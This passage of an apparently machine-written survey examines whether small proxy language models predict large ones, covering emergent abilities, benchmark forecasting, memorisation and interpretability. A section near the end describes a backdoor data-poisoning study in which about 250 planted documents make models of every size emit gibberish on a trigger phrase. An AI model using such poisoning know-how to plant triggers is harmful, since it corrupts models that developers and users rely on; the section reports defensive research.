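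Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it did better where the curves are most reliable and was easier to tune. Their choice matches the field's conclusion, but they knew that conclusion before they started. Without a known answer, someone who trusted the separate curves could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same runs. Zhao and colleagues' results with larger models also suggest that ease of tuning was the right thing to look at. HybridNorm, which uses post-norm in the feed-forward half of each layer, trained well with 24 layers and broke down with 28, though the 28-layer models were also wider.

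### An automated search

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent search for improvements to nanochat, his small open-source project for training language models. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent spent about two days on a 12-layer model and tried roughly 700 changes to the training code. About 20 of them lowered the validation loss, and their benefits added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12 if the hardware stayed the same.

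With 700 attempts, a few useless changes will probably seem to help by chance, so some of the 20 changes may do nothing. The faster 24-layer run shows only that they work as a group. Karpathy described a second round in a Hacker News comment. It cut the time further, to 1.65 hours, and this time the agent also wrote new architecture code, after he told it to look for ideas in a related project.

The step from 12 to 24 layers is larger than it sounds because nanochat's depth setting also controls the model's width and training length, according to programmerraja's *Nanochat*. If width doubles along with depth, the layers have eight times as many parameters. The step is still small compared with the distance to a current large model. A model with 24 to 26 layers has only about the capability of GPT-2, according to the project's documentation, copied on GitLink. On a machine with eight H100s,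 the 1.80-hour run takes about 14 GPU-hours, far less than Elgaar and Amiri's 410-million-parameter Pythia needed, even allowing for their older chips. The Evolved Transformer also came from an automated search, and in Tay and colleagues' runs its small advantage was gone by the next size up. Karpathy's changes still helped after one increase in size, but there is no published result for them on a much larger model.

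## Can small models predict what large models will be able to do?

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so even a very small model gives some information about the loss of a large one. Benchmark scores often don't improve as smoothly. All the models a research group can afford to train may do no better than guessing, while a model a hundred times larger gets most of the questions right.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

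*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On three-digit addition and subtraction, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and versions of Google's LaMDA did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored about as well as random guessing, and models with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

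A failure of this kind may be due to a model's size even when its design seems to be at fault. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 still did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues had few explanations, but they gave some reasons why real thresholds might exist. A problem that takes ten successive steps may need a network with at least about ten layers, and answering factual questions requires enough parameters to store the facts. If that is right, a shallow proxy could fail at a task however long it trains. They also stressed that better data or training could lower the size at which an ability appears.

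### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer counts only if every token is correct, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-token accuracy multiplied by itself once for each token:

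| Accuracy per token | Correct 10-token answers | Correct 100-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | Practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | Practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The models in the table improve steadily, but on 10-token answers the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model has a 91% chance of getting none right. With longer answers, the jump appears only in better models, which is one reason small models seem unable to solve mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how much of the digit sequence was correct in addition problems, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

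Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But accuracy has a threshold on those tasks too, because a rising probability for the right option doesn't change accuracy until it exceeds the probability of every other option. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models that scored near chance. They still couldn't tell from this at what model size accuracy would start to rise.

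Later reviews accept part of the scoring explanation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that Schaeffer and colleagues used a very strict cutoff to count emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, which would make such abilities look rarer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during a single training run.

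### Some jumps depend on the random seed

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others failing badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher who trains only one model per size therefore sees a jump at whatever size a run first succeeds.

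The clusters remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them. They also found a real minimum size for success. Models with one layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

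Pretraining a language model many times costs too much, so they used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more, while all the larger model's runs scored around 25% or better. Since guessing gives 25%, the split mostly reflects whether the model had learned to answer with one of the four letters, and it provides little evidence about knowledge. Resetting two layers is also a much smaller change than training from scratch.

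Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude from a single run that a proxy model lacks an ability. If a fifth of runs at that size succeed, three runs with different seeds will all fail about half the time.

### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

Forecasting a benchmark score usually takes two steps, first predicting loss from compute and then predicting accuracy from loss with an S-shaped curve. *DataDecide* tried this method, and Meta used it for Llama 3.

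The S-shaped curve is hard to fit if the small models are all near chance. These two invented curves describe a test with four options per question:

| Loss on correct answers | Accuracy, curve 1 | Accuracy, curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25.5% | 25.6% |
| 1.8 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 1.4 | 33.9% | 31.2% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 48.3% |

Small models with losses between 1.8 and 2.0 can't show which curve is right, but their accuracy forecasts for a target model with a loss of 1.0 differ by 14 points between the two curves. Errors in the loss predicted in the first step add to this uncertainty. On the steep part of curve 1, an error of 0.05 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost 5 points.

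Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit accuracy to compute directly:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If Q rises from 0.20 to 0.30 with ten times the compute, the formula predicts 0.41 after another tenfold increase. On a four-option test, those values correspond to accuracies of 40%, 48% and 55%.

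The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. It fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct forecasts had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the small runs better but gave worse forecasts. The 2.0% seems to cover only the multiple-choice benchmarks, since the average error over all twelve benchmarks was 4.7%. The error was 9.7% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 13.4% on LBPP (a coding test).

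These forecasts are good when they extrapolate only a little beyond thescale of the fitted runs. The largest of those runs took about three times the compute of Pythia-1B, which is already too much for most university groups. Krajewski and colleagues also left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they report that the forecasts become reliable only beyond an amount of compute that varies by task. The direct method therefore doesn't help a group whose models all still score near chance.

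### How many tasks follow a simple trend?

Twelve popular benchmarks may also be unusually well behaved. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to data from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several web corpora and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the validation loss L, for example

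score = a · e^(c·L) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or got worse as the loss fell.

Lourie, Hu and Cho got the 39% by classifying the shapes of existing curves, not by forecasting the scores of larger models, so it isn't the share of forecasts that succeed, though people often cite it that way. They counted a task with a jump as irregular even if an S-shaped curve would describe it well. Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments. BoolQ showed no trend in the *DataDecide* models but did show one in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*, which used a different number of answer options.

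They also found that the text used to measure loss can change how models trained on different corpora compare, which is more troubling for small experiments. Researchers have to measure both models' losses on the same text, and they have to choose that text. On CoQA, a set of questions about conversations, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to do better than models trained on C4 that had the same loss on C4's validation text. Among models with the same loss on a collection of computer code, those trained on C4 seemed to do better.

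### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

If the training data stays the same, loss is a much better guide. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints of transformers and of Mamba, a state-space model. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the training data moved the whole curve. Changing the architecture or the tokeniser moved it only slightly, and model size, context length and optimiser settings hardly mattered. Three of their models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, illustrate this:

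| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 417 million parameters | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, 421 million | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Transformer, 417 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |

The two transformers predict general text equally well, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, predicts the answers far better. The two models trained on C4 perform almost the same, despite having completely different designs.

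In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on this result to judge architectures by loss alone, so they limit their method to research that keeps the data fixed. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, not accuracy. One of their Mamba models followed the curve even though it never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. The averages also hide some differences between architectures. The transformer and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on that corpus, but the transformer's loss was 0.46 higher on ARC Easy.

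The sigmoid attention model that lost 16 points of accuracy for a 2.4% increase in loss shows how badly the rule can fail. Mixtures of experts are a more important exception because so many current models use them. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained a large family of these models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active for each token. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, accuracy followed the training loss regardless of the number of experts. Adding experts kept lowering the training and validation loss, but beyond a certain point it made the models worse at GSM8K's math problems. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token solved more of these problems.

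Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematical reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all experts, while recall of facts kept improving with more parameters. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation at test time removed this difference. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a weaker form of it. Benchmark errors mostly followed pretraining loss at every level of sparsity, but on some tasks sparser models did worse than expected from their loss, possibly because they do less computation per token.

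When two models are dense, use standard attention and were trained on the same data, equal loss is therefore reasonable evidence of equal ability, at least on tests of knowledge and common sense. It is weak evidence about reasoning when the proxy is dense and the target is a mixture of experts, or when the experiment changes how attention weighs tokens.

### Benchmarks that are worth running on small models

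A researcher can find out which benchmarks are useful at small scale before making any decisions with them. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define two quantities for a benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, over models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation ÷ average, over the last few checkpoints of one run

Suppose that models score between 30% and 34% on one benchmark, and that a single model's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across checkpoints. On another benchmark, models score between 25% and 40%, and the standard deviation across a single model's checkpoints is 3 points. If the average score is the same, dividing the range by the standard deviation gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 for the first benchmark and 5 for the second, so the first is more useful despite its narrower range.

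Measuring noise this way needs no extra training. To test whether it can replace the usual measure, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in half of them and the data order in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match).

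They then used the *DataDecide* models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of the 25 recipes at 1 billion parameters. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone explained little. Noise in a large model's score also limits how reliably that score can be forecast. In forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores, noise across that model's checkpoints explained 43% of the variation in error across 30 tasks.

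Researchers can improve a poor ratio by averaging the scores of several checkpoints, switching from accuracy to a continuous score, or dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Some subsets with fewer than half of the questions led to better decisions than the full set. However, the ratio has to be compared with what chance alone would produce. If the scores of 25 models differ only by chance, the gap between the highest and the lowest will average about 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio of about 4 in a comparison of that size is no evidence that the benchmark can separate the models.

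### Scoring small models on a stronger model's reasoning

For reasoning tasks, even a continuous score on the benchmark's own answer can be too noisy. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, introduce a method called *rBridge*. A leading large model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers measure how well the small model predicts that text. They weight each token by the large model's own confidence in it:

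score = average of wᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the small model's probability for token i and wᵢ is the large model's, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights are meant to emphasise steps that matter to the solution over formatting and turns of phrase. Written-out reasoning also looks more like ordinary training text than a bare answer does, and a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on it was 75% lower on average. Generating the reasoning costs less than $10 per benchmark.

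Koh and colleagues tested rBridge in three ways:

| Proxy → target | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7–98 million → 1.2 billion parameters | The 25 *DataDecide* recipes | Decision accuracy of up to 80.8%, with at least 100 times less compute than other scores needed for the same accuracy |
| 1 billion → 13 and 32 billion | Length of training on one corpus, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens | Average error of 1.4 and 1.5 points on six benchmarks |
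| 1 billion → 7 billion | A second corpus, using the curve fitted to the first | Errors of 0.04 to 1.4 points on four benchmarks and 9.7 on a fifth |

The method's most impressive numbers come from the second test. When Koh and colleagues used the small model's accuracy to predict the 32-billion-parameter model's, the average error was 19.8 points. But every data point in that test comes from the same corpus, and both models improve as training goes on, so any score that improves steadily will correlate with the large model's accuracy. Fitting the curve also requires the large model's results. The test shows that a small model can help researchers decide whether to keep training a large one, but not that it can pick the corpus that will make a 32-billion-parameter model reason best.

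The third test does compare corpora, but only two. rBridge ranked them correctly on all five benchmarks, while always choosing the first corpus would have been right on four. On the fifth, MATH500, the two large models scored 2.8% and 3.6%, a difference of four questions.

Most of the benefit comes from the written-out reasoning and very little from the weights. Without the weights, the average error for the 32-billion-parameter target was 1.54 points instead of 1.48, so a group that can't get token probabilities from a commercial model loses little by leaving the weights out.

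In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) also have a model read expert solutions, but they compute 80 scores from its predictions. Each score combines one of ten measures (such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses) with one of eight ways of weighting tokens. A simple ranking algorithm learns which combination of scores goes with high accuracy.

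They tested this on 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six hard benchmarks, including olympiad mathematics and graduate-level science. The algorithm learned from four benchmarks and ranked the models on the other two. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these correlations correspond to ordering about 81%, 62% and 61% of model pairs correctly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' work would lead us to expect the poor result for loss, since the 18 models came from six families with different training data.

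The method needs no test results for the task being predicted, which is useful when a test requires human experts or expensive laboratory work, but it does need accuracies on other tasks to train the ranking algorithm. With a single score instead of a learned combination, the correlation fell to 0.54. This experiment also ranked finished models, so it didn't test whether small models can predict large ones. Patel and colleagues tested that separately on the *DataDecide* recipes, using proxies of 4 to 90 million parameters. Their best score ranked the recipes for a 1-billion-parameter target as well as direct testing did, with about 10,000 times less compute. In a third test, which followed models through training, they forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of other methods.

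### What still needs a larger model

With better scores, researchers can use small models to rank training data for tasks the models can't do, but to study the ability itself they still need a model that has it. A model that solves no mathematics problems produces no correct solutions to analyse, and researchers can't use it to learn whether step-by-step prompting helps or which kinds of mistake remain after further training. Wei and colleagues found that, in the models of 2022, such prompting began to help only at around 100 billion parameters.

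Koh and colleagues cite a study by Du and colleagues in which models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters did no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K but improved smoothly on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. Jha and colleagues found something similar with their mixture-of-experts and dense models. Even models with 1 billion active parameters stayed near chance on every benchmark except HellaSwag, although their loss on the answers loosely followed validation loss. Koh and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model became slightly less accurate on MATH500 over trillions of tokens, while the larger models improved.

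These sizes depend heavily on the training data. Koh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 10.5% of GSM8K after 1 trillion tokens, or about 4.2 × 10²² operations. Krajewski and colleagues' largest models used no more compute, and their reported errors imply a score of nearly 60%. A tenth of their training text was mathematical reasoning. Their models trained only on C4 did no better than chance in mathematics and code. It therefore makes sense to check whether a proxy's training data covers a subject before attributing a missing ability to the proxy's size.

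To predict with the least compute whether a planned model will have an ability, researchers can test a published model of the same size that was trained on similar text for much longer. If that model scores at chance, the planned model almost certainly will too. If it scores above chance and the developers have released earlier checkpoints, testing those shows roughly how many tokens of training the ability takes.

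The scaling law gives a second check, as long as equal loss means roughly equal ability. With the newer constants, it predicts a loss of about 2.26 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the same as for a model with just under 4 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Unlimited data would lower the 1-billion-parameter model's loss only to 2.17, which a 7-billion-parameter model reaches after 140 billion tokens. If an ability first appears in models with a loss below 2.17, training a 1-billion-parameter proxy for longer on the same kind of text won't produce it.

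## Do small models memorise and compute as large ones do?

Some researchers train small models to find out how large ones behave rather than how to improve them. They may want to know whether a model will leak private text, whether someone could tamper with it through its training data, or how it arrives at an answer, none of which they could learn from a forecast of the loss.

### How much will a large model memorise?

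A language model is usually said to have *memorised* a passage if it continues the passage word for word when given the beginning. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of their training sequences and counted a sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The models had 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. The largest had memorised 1.62% of about 146 million sequences, or roughly 2.4 million.

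They then treated each smaller model as a forecast of the largest one. *Precision* is the share of the small model's memorised sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model also memorised. *Recall* is the share of the large model's memorised sequences that the small model had memorised too. Dividing recall by precision shows how much the small model memorised relative to the large one, which gives the last column:

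| Parameters | Precision | Recall | Share of all sequences memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.33% |
| 160 million | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.49% |
| 410 million | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.69% |
| 1 billion | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.89% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.97% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.909 | 0.658 | 1.17% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 | 1.46% |
| 12 billion | – | – | 1.62% |

The total amount grows smoothly with model size. A straight line through the results of only the three smallest models, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would give about 1.4% for the largest model. That is 15% too low, but still a useful forecast from models at least 29 times smaller.

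The percentage of text that an attack can extract from a model depends heavily on the kind of text. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) extracted 38.9% of a test set from a 3-billion-parameter code model and 45.5% from a 15-billion-parameter one. The attack recovered up to 75% of the software licences in the set but only 30% of the code and documentation. A researcher can therefore hope to apply the trend with model size to other text, but not the percentages.

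Even a trend across several small models can fail to predict how much larger ones memorise. For *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers continued training finished models on 200 documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the documents on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47% and 67%. Anyone who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that six passes cause almost no memorisation. Exact copying is scored as all or nothing, so part of this jump may have the same cause as the sudden jumps on benchmarks. The researchers also used the same hyperparameters for every model, which they suspect is why a 405-billion-parameter model memorised more slowly than the 70-billion ones.

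*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger transformers needed fewer presentations to memorise random sequences of zeros and ones, and that large ones could memorise a sequence after a single presentation. No model can guess such sequences, so being better at guessing how a text continues cannot be the whole reason large models seem to memorise more. Memorising and guessing are harder to separate with ordinary text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that when a model seems to have memorised a text it saw only once, it is often reconstructing a template or a common pattern.

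### Which passages will it memorise?

A developer who is worried about one person's address needs to know whether the model will memorise that particular passage. Small models are much worse at predicting this. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia did not memorise 45% of the sequences that the 12-billion one did. By the figures in the table, the larger model has memorised 1.6% of all passages, and 0.7% of those the smaller one hasn't. If the proxy has 70 million parameters, finding that it hasn't memorised a passage lowers the risk only to 1.3%. Finding that the proxy has memorised a passage is far more informative, since the 12-billion model also memorised 93% of what the 1.4-billion one did.

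Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues found nearly the same recall for the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text. When they required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, recall fell further, to 0.497 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Another way to predict what the large model will memorise is to check its own unfinished training run. After 16% of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had a recall of 0.500, while the finished 1.4-billion model reached 0.554 with less compute. After 58% of its training, the large model reached 0.711, while the finished 6.9-billion model reached 0.795 with about the same compute. The comparison is rough, because the figures for unfinished runs cover only the first 23 million sequences. At budgets below about 1% of the target's compute, larger models did better than smaller ones that had used the same compute.

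An error in the analysis code greatly inflated recall for checkpoints from unfinished runs in an earlier draft of the paper. Biderman, Khan and colleagues still describe these checkpoints as better predictors than smaller finished models, but the corrected figures don't support that at most compute budgets. They consider the main question, which sequences a large model will memorise, to be open.

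Two newer methods predict memorisation without small proxy models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the loss on each sequence changes during training and which parameters are responsible. Its predictions were better than those from the loss alone, especially for larger models and early in training. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) covers only fine-tuning, and uses the results of one run to predict which sequences later runs will memorise from new data.

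### Smaller corpora and memorisation

A proxy's smaller size reduces memorisation, but a proxy is usually trained on less text as well, which increases it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a web corpus, with 1 to 256 copies of each. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every test when it was trained on the larger corpus. It also needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the 1-billion-parameter model did.

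A small model trained on a small corpus therefore has two errors in opposite directions, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel. Random sampling adds a third, because it also removes most copies of a repeated passage.

Memorisation also depends on when the text appears in training. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted the passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread the copies throughout. This is a problem for Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues' proposal to place sensitive text early so that an unfinished run could serve as a warning, because the early checkpoint might show memorisation that the finished model has lost.

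Exact copying is also an insensitive measure for small experiments. The 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on a Wikipedia passage after training on four copies of it, but a difference in exact copying appeared only at 16 copies.

### Why fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for pretraining

Pretraining a model just to test whether it leaks a few documents is expensive, so many privacy researchers instead fine-tune an already pretrained model on the documents for several epochs. König and colleagues argue that this tends to overstate how much a model would leak if the same text had appeared once in its pretraining data.

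Fine-tuning for several epochs gives a model more chances to memorise a text than a single pass of pretraining does, and almost no time to forget it. For example, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 documents for ten epochs trains on each document ten times, the last time no more than 1,000 documents before training ends. In a single pass through Pythia's 146 million sequences, a model trains on each sequence once and then, on average, on 73 million others.

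König and colleagues cite evidence that privacy leakage rises with the number of epochs, and that models typically soon forget examples from early in a single-pass run. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that memorisation rises faster when the fine-tuning set is smaller. For real pretraining, Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite tests on Pythia models of *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The attacks barely did better than guessing, so a developer who relied on fine-tuning experiments might accept a worse model in return for privacy protection that it didn't need.

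The bias doesn't always run in this direction. In *Democratizing AI*, models of up to 13 billion parameters memorised almost nothing from six passes of further training, so fine-tuning a small model could make a large one look safer than it is. The 405-billion-parameter model could already reproduce more than 10% of the comparison documents before the experiment began, so models can memorise a good deal in ordinary pretraining. And fine-tuning is the right experiment if a company plans to fine-tune on private records.

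### Does the number or the share of bad documents matter?

In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the newer study described here, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models and their training data grew.

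Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

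A small study that reported only the percentage would have been badly misleading. In the table, the last column shows how many documents an attacker would seem to need if the share that worked on the smallest model had to stay the same:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
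| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The estimate for the largest model would be about 22 times too high. Random subsets can be similarly misleading. A 1% sample of a corpus with 250 bad documents contains two or three of them, so a proxy trained on it would probably look safe.

The number required may not be exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the threshold could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5, which is still small beside a 22-fold change in the share. They trained 72 models in all, with three seeds for each combination, and the result also held when they trained the two smaller models on half or twice as much text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of bad examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which they varied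 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Extra clean text protects against memorisation in *Hubble* but hardly at all against poisoning. One possible reason is that a model learns the same simple response from all the poisoned documents but has to learn each biography separately. Another is that the attack's effect was far above the threshold for success, which could hide a modest weakening. Neither study tests these explanations. The main poisoning comparison also enlarged the model along with the corpus, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

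The experiments cover only a few narrow behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second attack, which made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether poisoning during pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models receive.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out, step by step, how a network produces its answers. Most of this work uses small models, so it matters exactly what is supposed to carry over to large ones. Two models can follow the same algorithm with different components, or show the same broad pattern during training while following different algorithms.

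In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for *circuits* in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is the smallest set of attention heads, feed-forward networks and connections that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model. To test each circuit, they replaced the signals in the rest of the network with signals from a different input, and required the circuit to keep at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

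One of their four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models solved it in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that one name, John, appears twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer the last heads away from John.
3. The last heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output, while others lower the score of the repeated name.

The same algorithm appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and persisted for the rest of training, but the heads that carried it out changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task. A claim about a particular head may therefore not hold later in the same run, let alone in a larger model with a different number of layers.

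The algorithm also differed slightly across model sizes. The 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to spot the repeated name, and the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The evidence for a shared algorithm comes from measuring how much of each step the expected heads explain. They explained more than 70% of the last step but generally only more than 50% overall, so other mechanisms could also be involved.

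The heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every model size, or roughly 1,000 to 4,000 training steps at Pythia's batch size. A proxy trained on 1 billion tokens might therefore not have them. All the models used the same batch size, so the study can't show whether the number of tokens or the number of steps determines when the heads appear. Training a proxy with smaller batches would separate the two.

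Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Their models also all came from one family trained on the same data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite studies in which changing only the random seed moved the most important heads to different layers, and some in which it changed the algorithm itself. Researchers should therefore compare a few seeds at one size before attributing a difference to scale.

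### Similar patterns, different abilities

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, compared Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters using a much coarser measure. It estimates how many directions a model's internal representations occupy when it reads a set of prompts:

effective dimensions = exp(−Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the relative strength of direction i. Two equally strong directions give 2, and a 90/10 split gives about 1.4.

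On all seven sets of prompts, this number fell by 50 to 90% within the first 256 training steps and then partly recovered. The seven sets ranked in the same order in the smallest and middle models, and only one neighbouring pair was swapped in the largest, for a rank correlation of 0.964. The lowest value each set reached was also similar in the smallest and largest models, differing by 4 to 22% for six of the sets. The difference was 41% for in-context learning, where a model learns a new task from examples in the prompt, perhaps because the value was small to begin with. That set also had only 16 prompts.

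The agreement in ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because it seems to have been there before the models had learned anything. It was above 0.92 at every shared checkpoint except step 32. Random web passages vary more than short sums do, so they would probably occupy more directions in almost any network.

Billa also trained much smaller transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on arithmetic and other simple tasks. For modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, the lowest value stayed near 2 at every size. For multiplication, it rose as the models grew. A researcher who measured only one small model couldn't have known which task's value would stay the same in larger models.

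In a harder task, the model has to work out the order of several objects from clues. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% for the first 10,000 steps and 50% at the end of training, while the 410-million-parameter model peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Both showed the same early dip, to 7.8 and 6.8 effective dimensions at step 32, and the larger model recovered by step 1,000. Billa regards the dip and recovery as a precursor that came about 49,000 steps before the ability, but the smaller model also had the dip and never learned to do the task reliably.

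## How can a reduced study be designed, and what may it claim?

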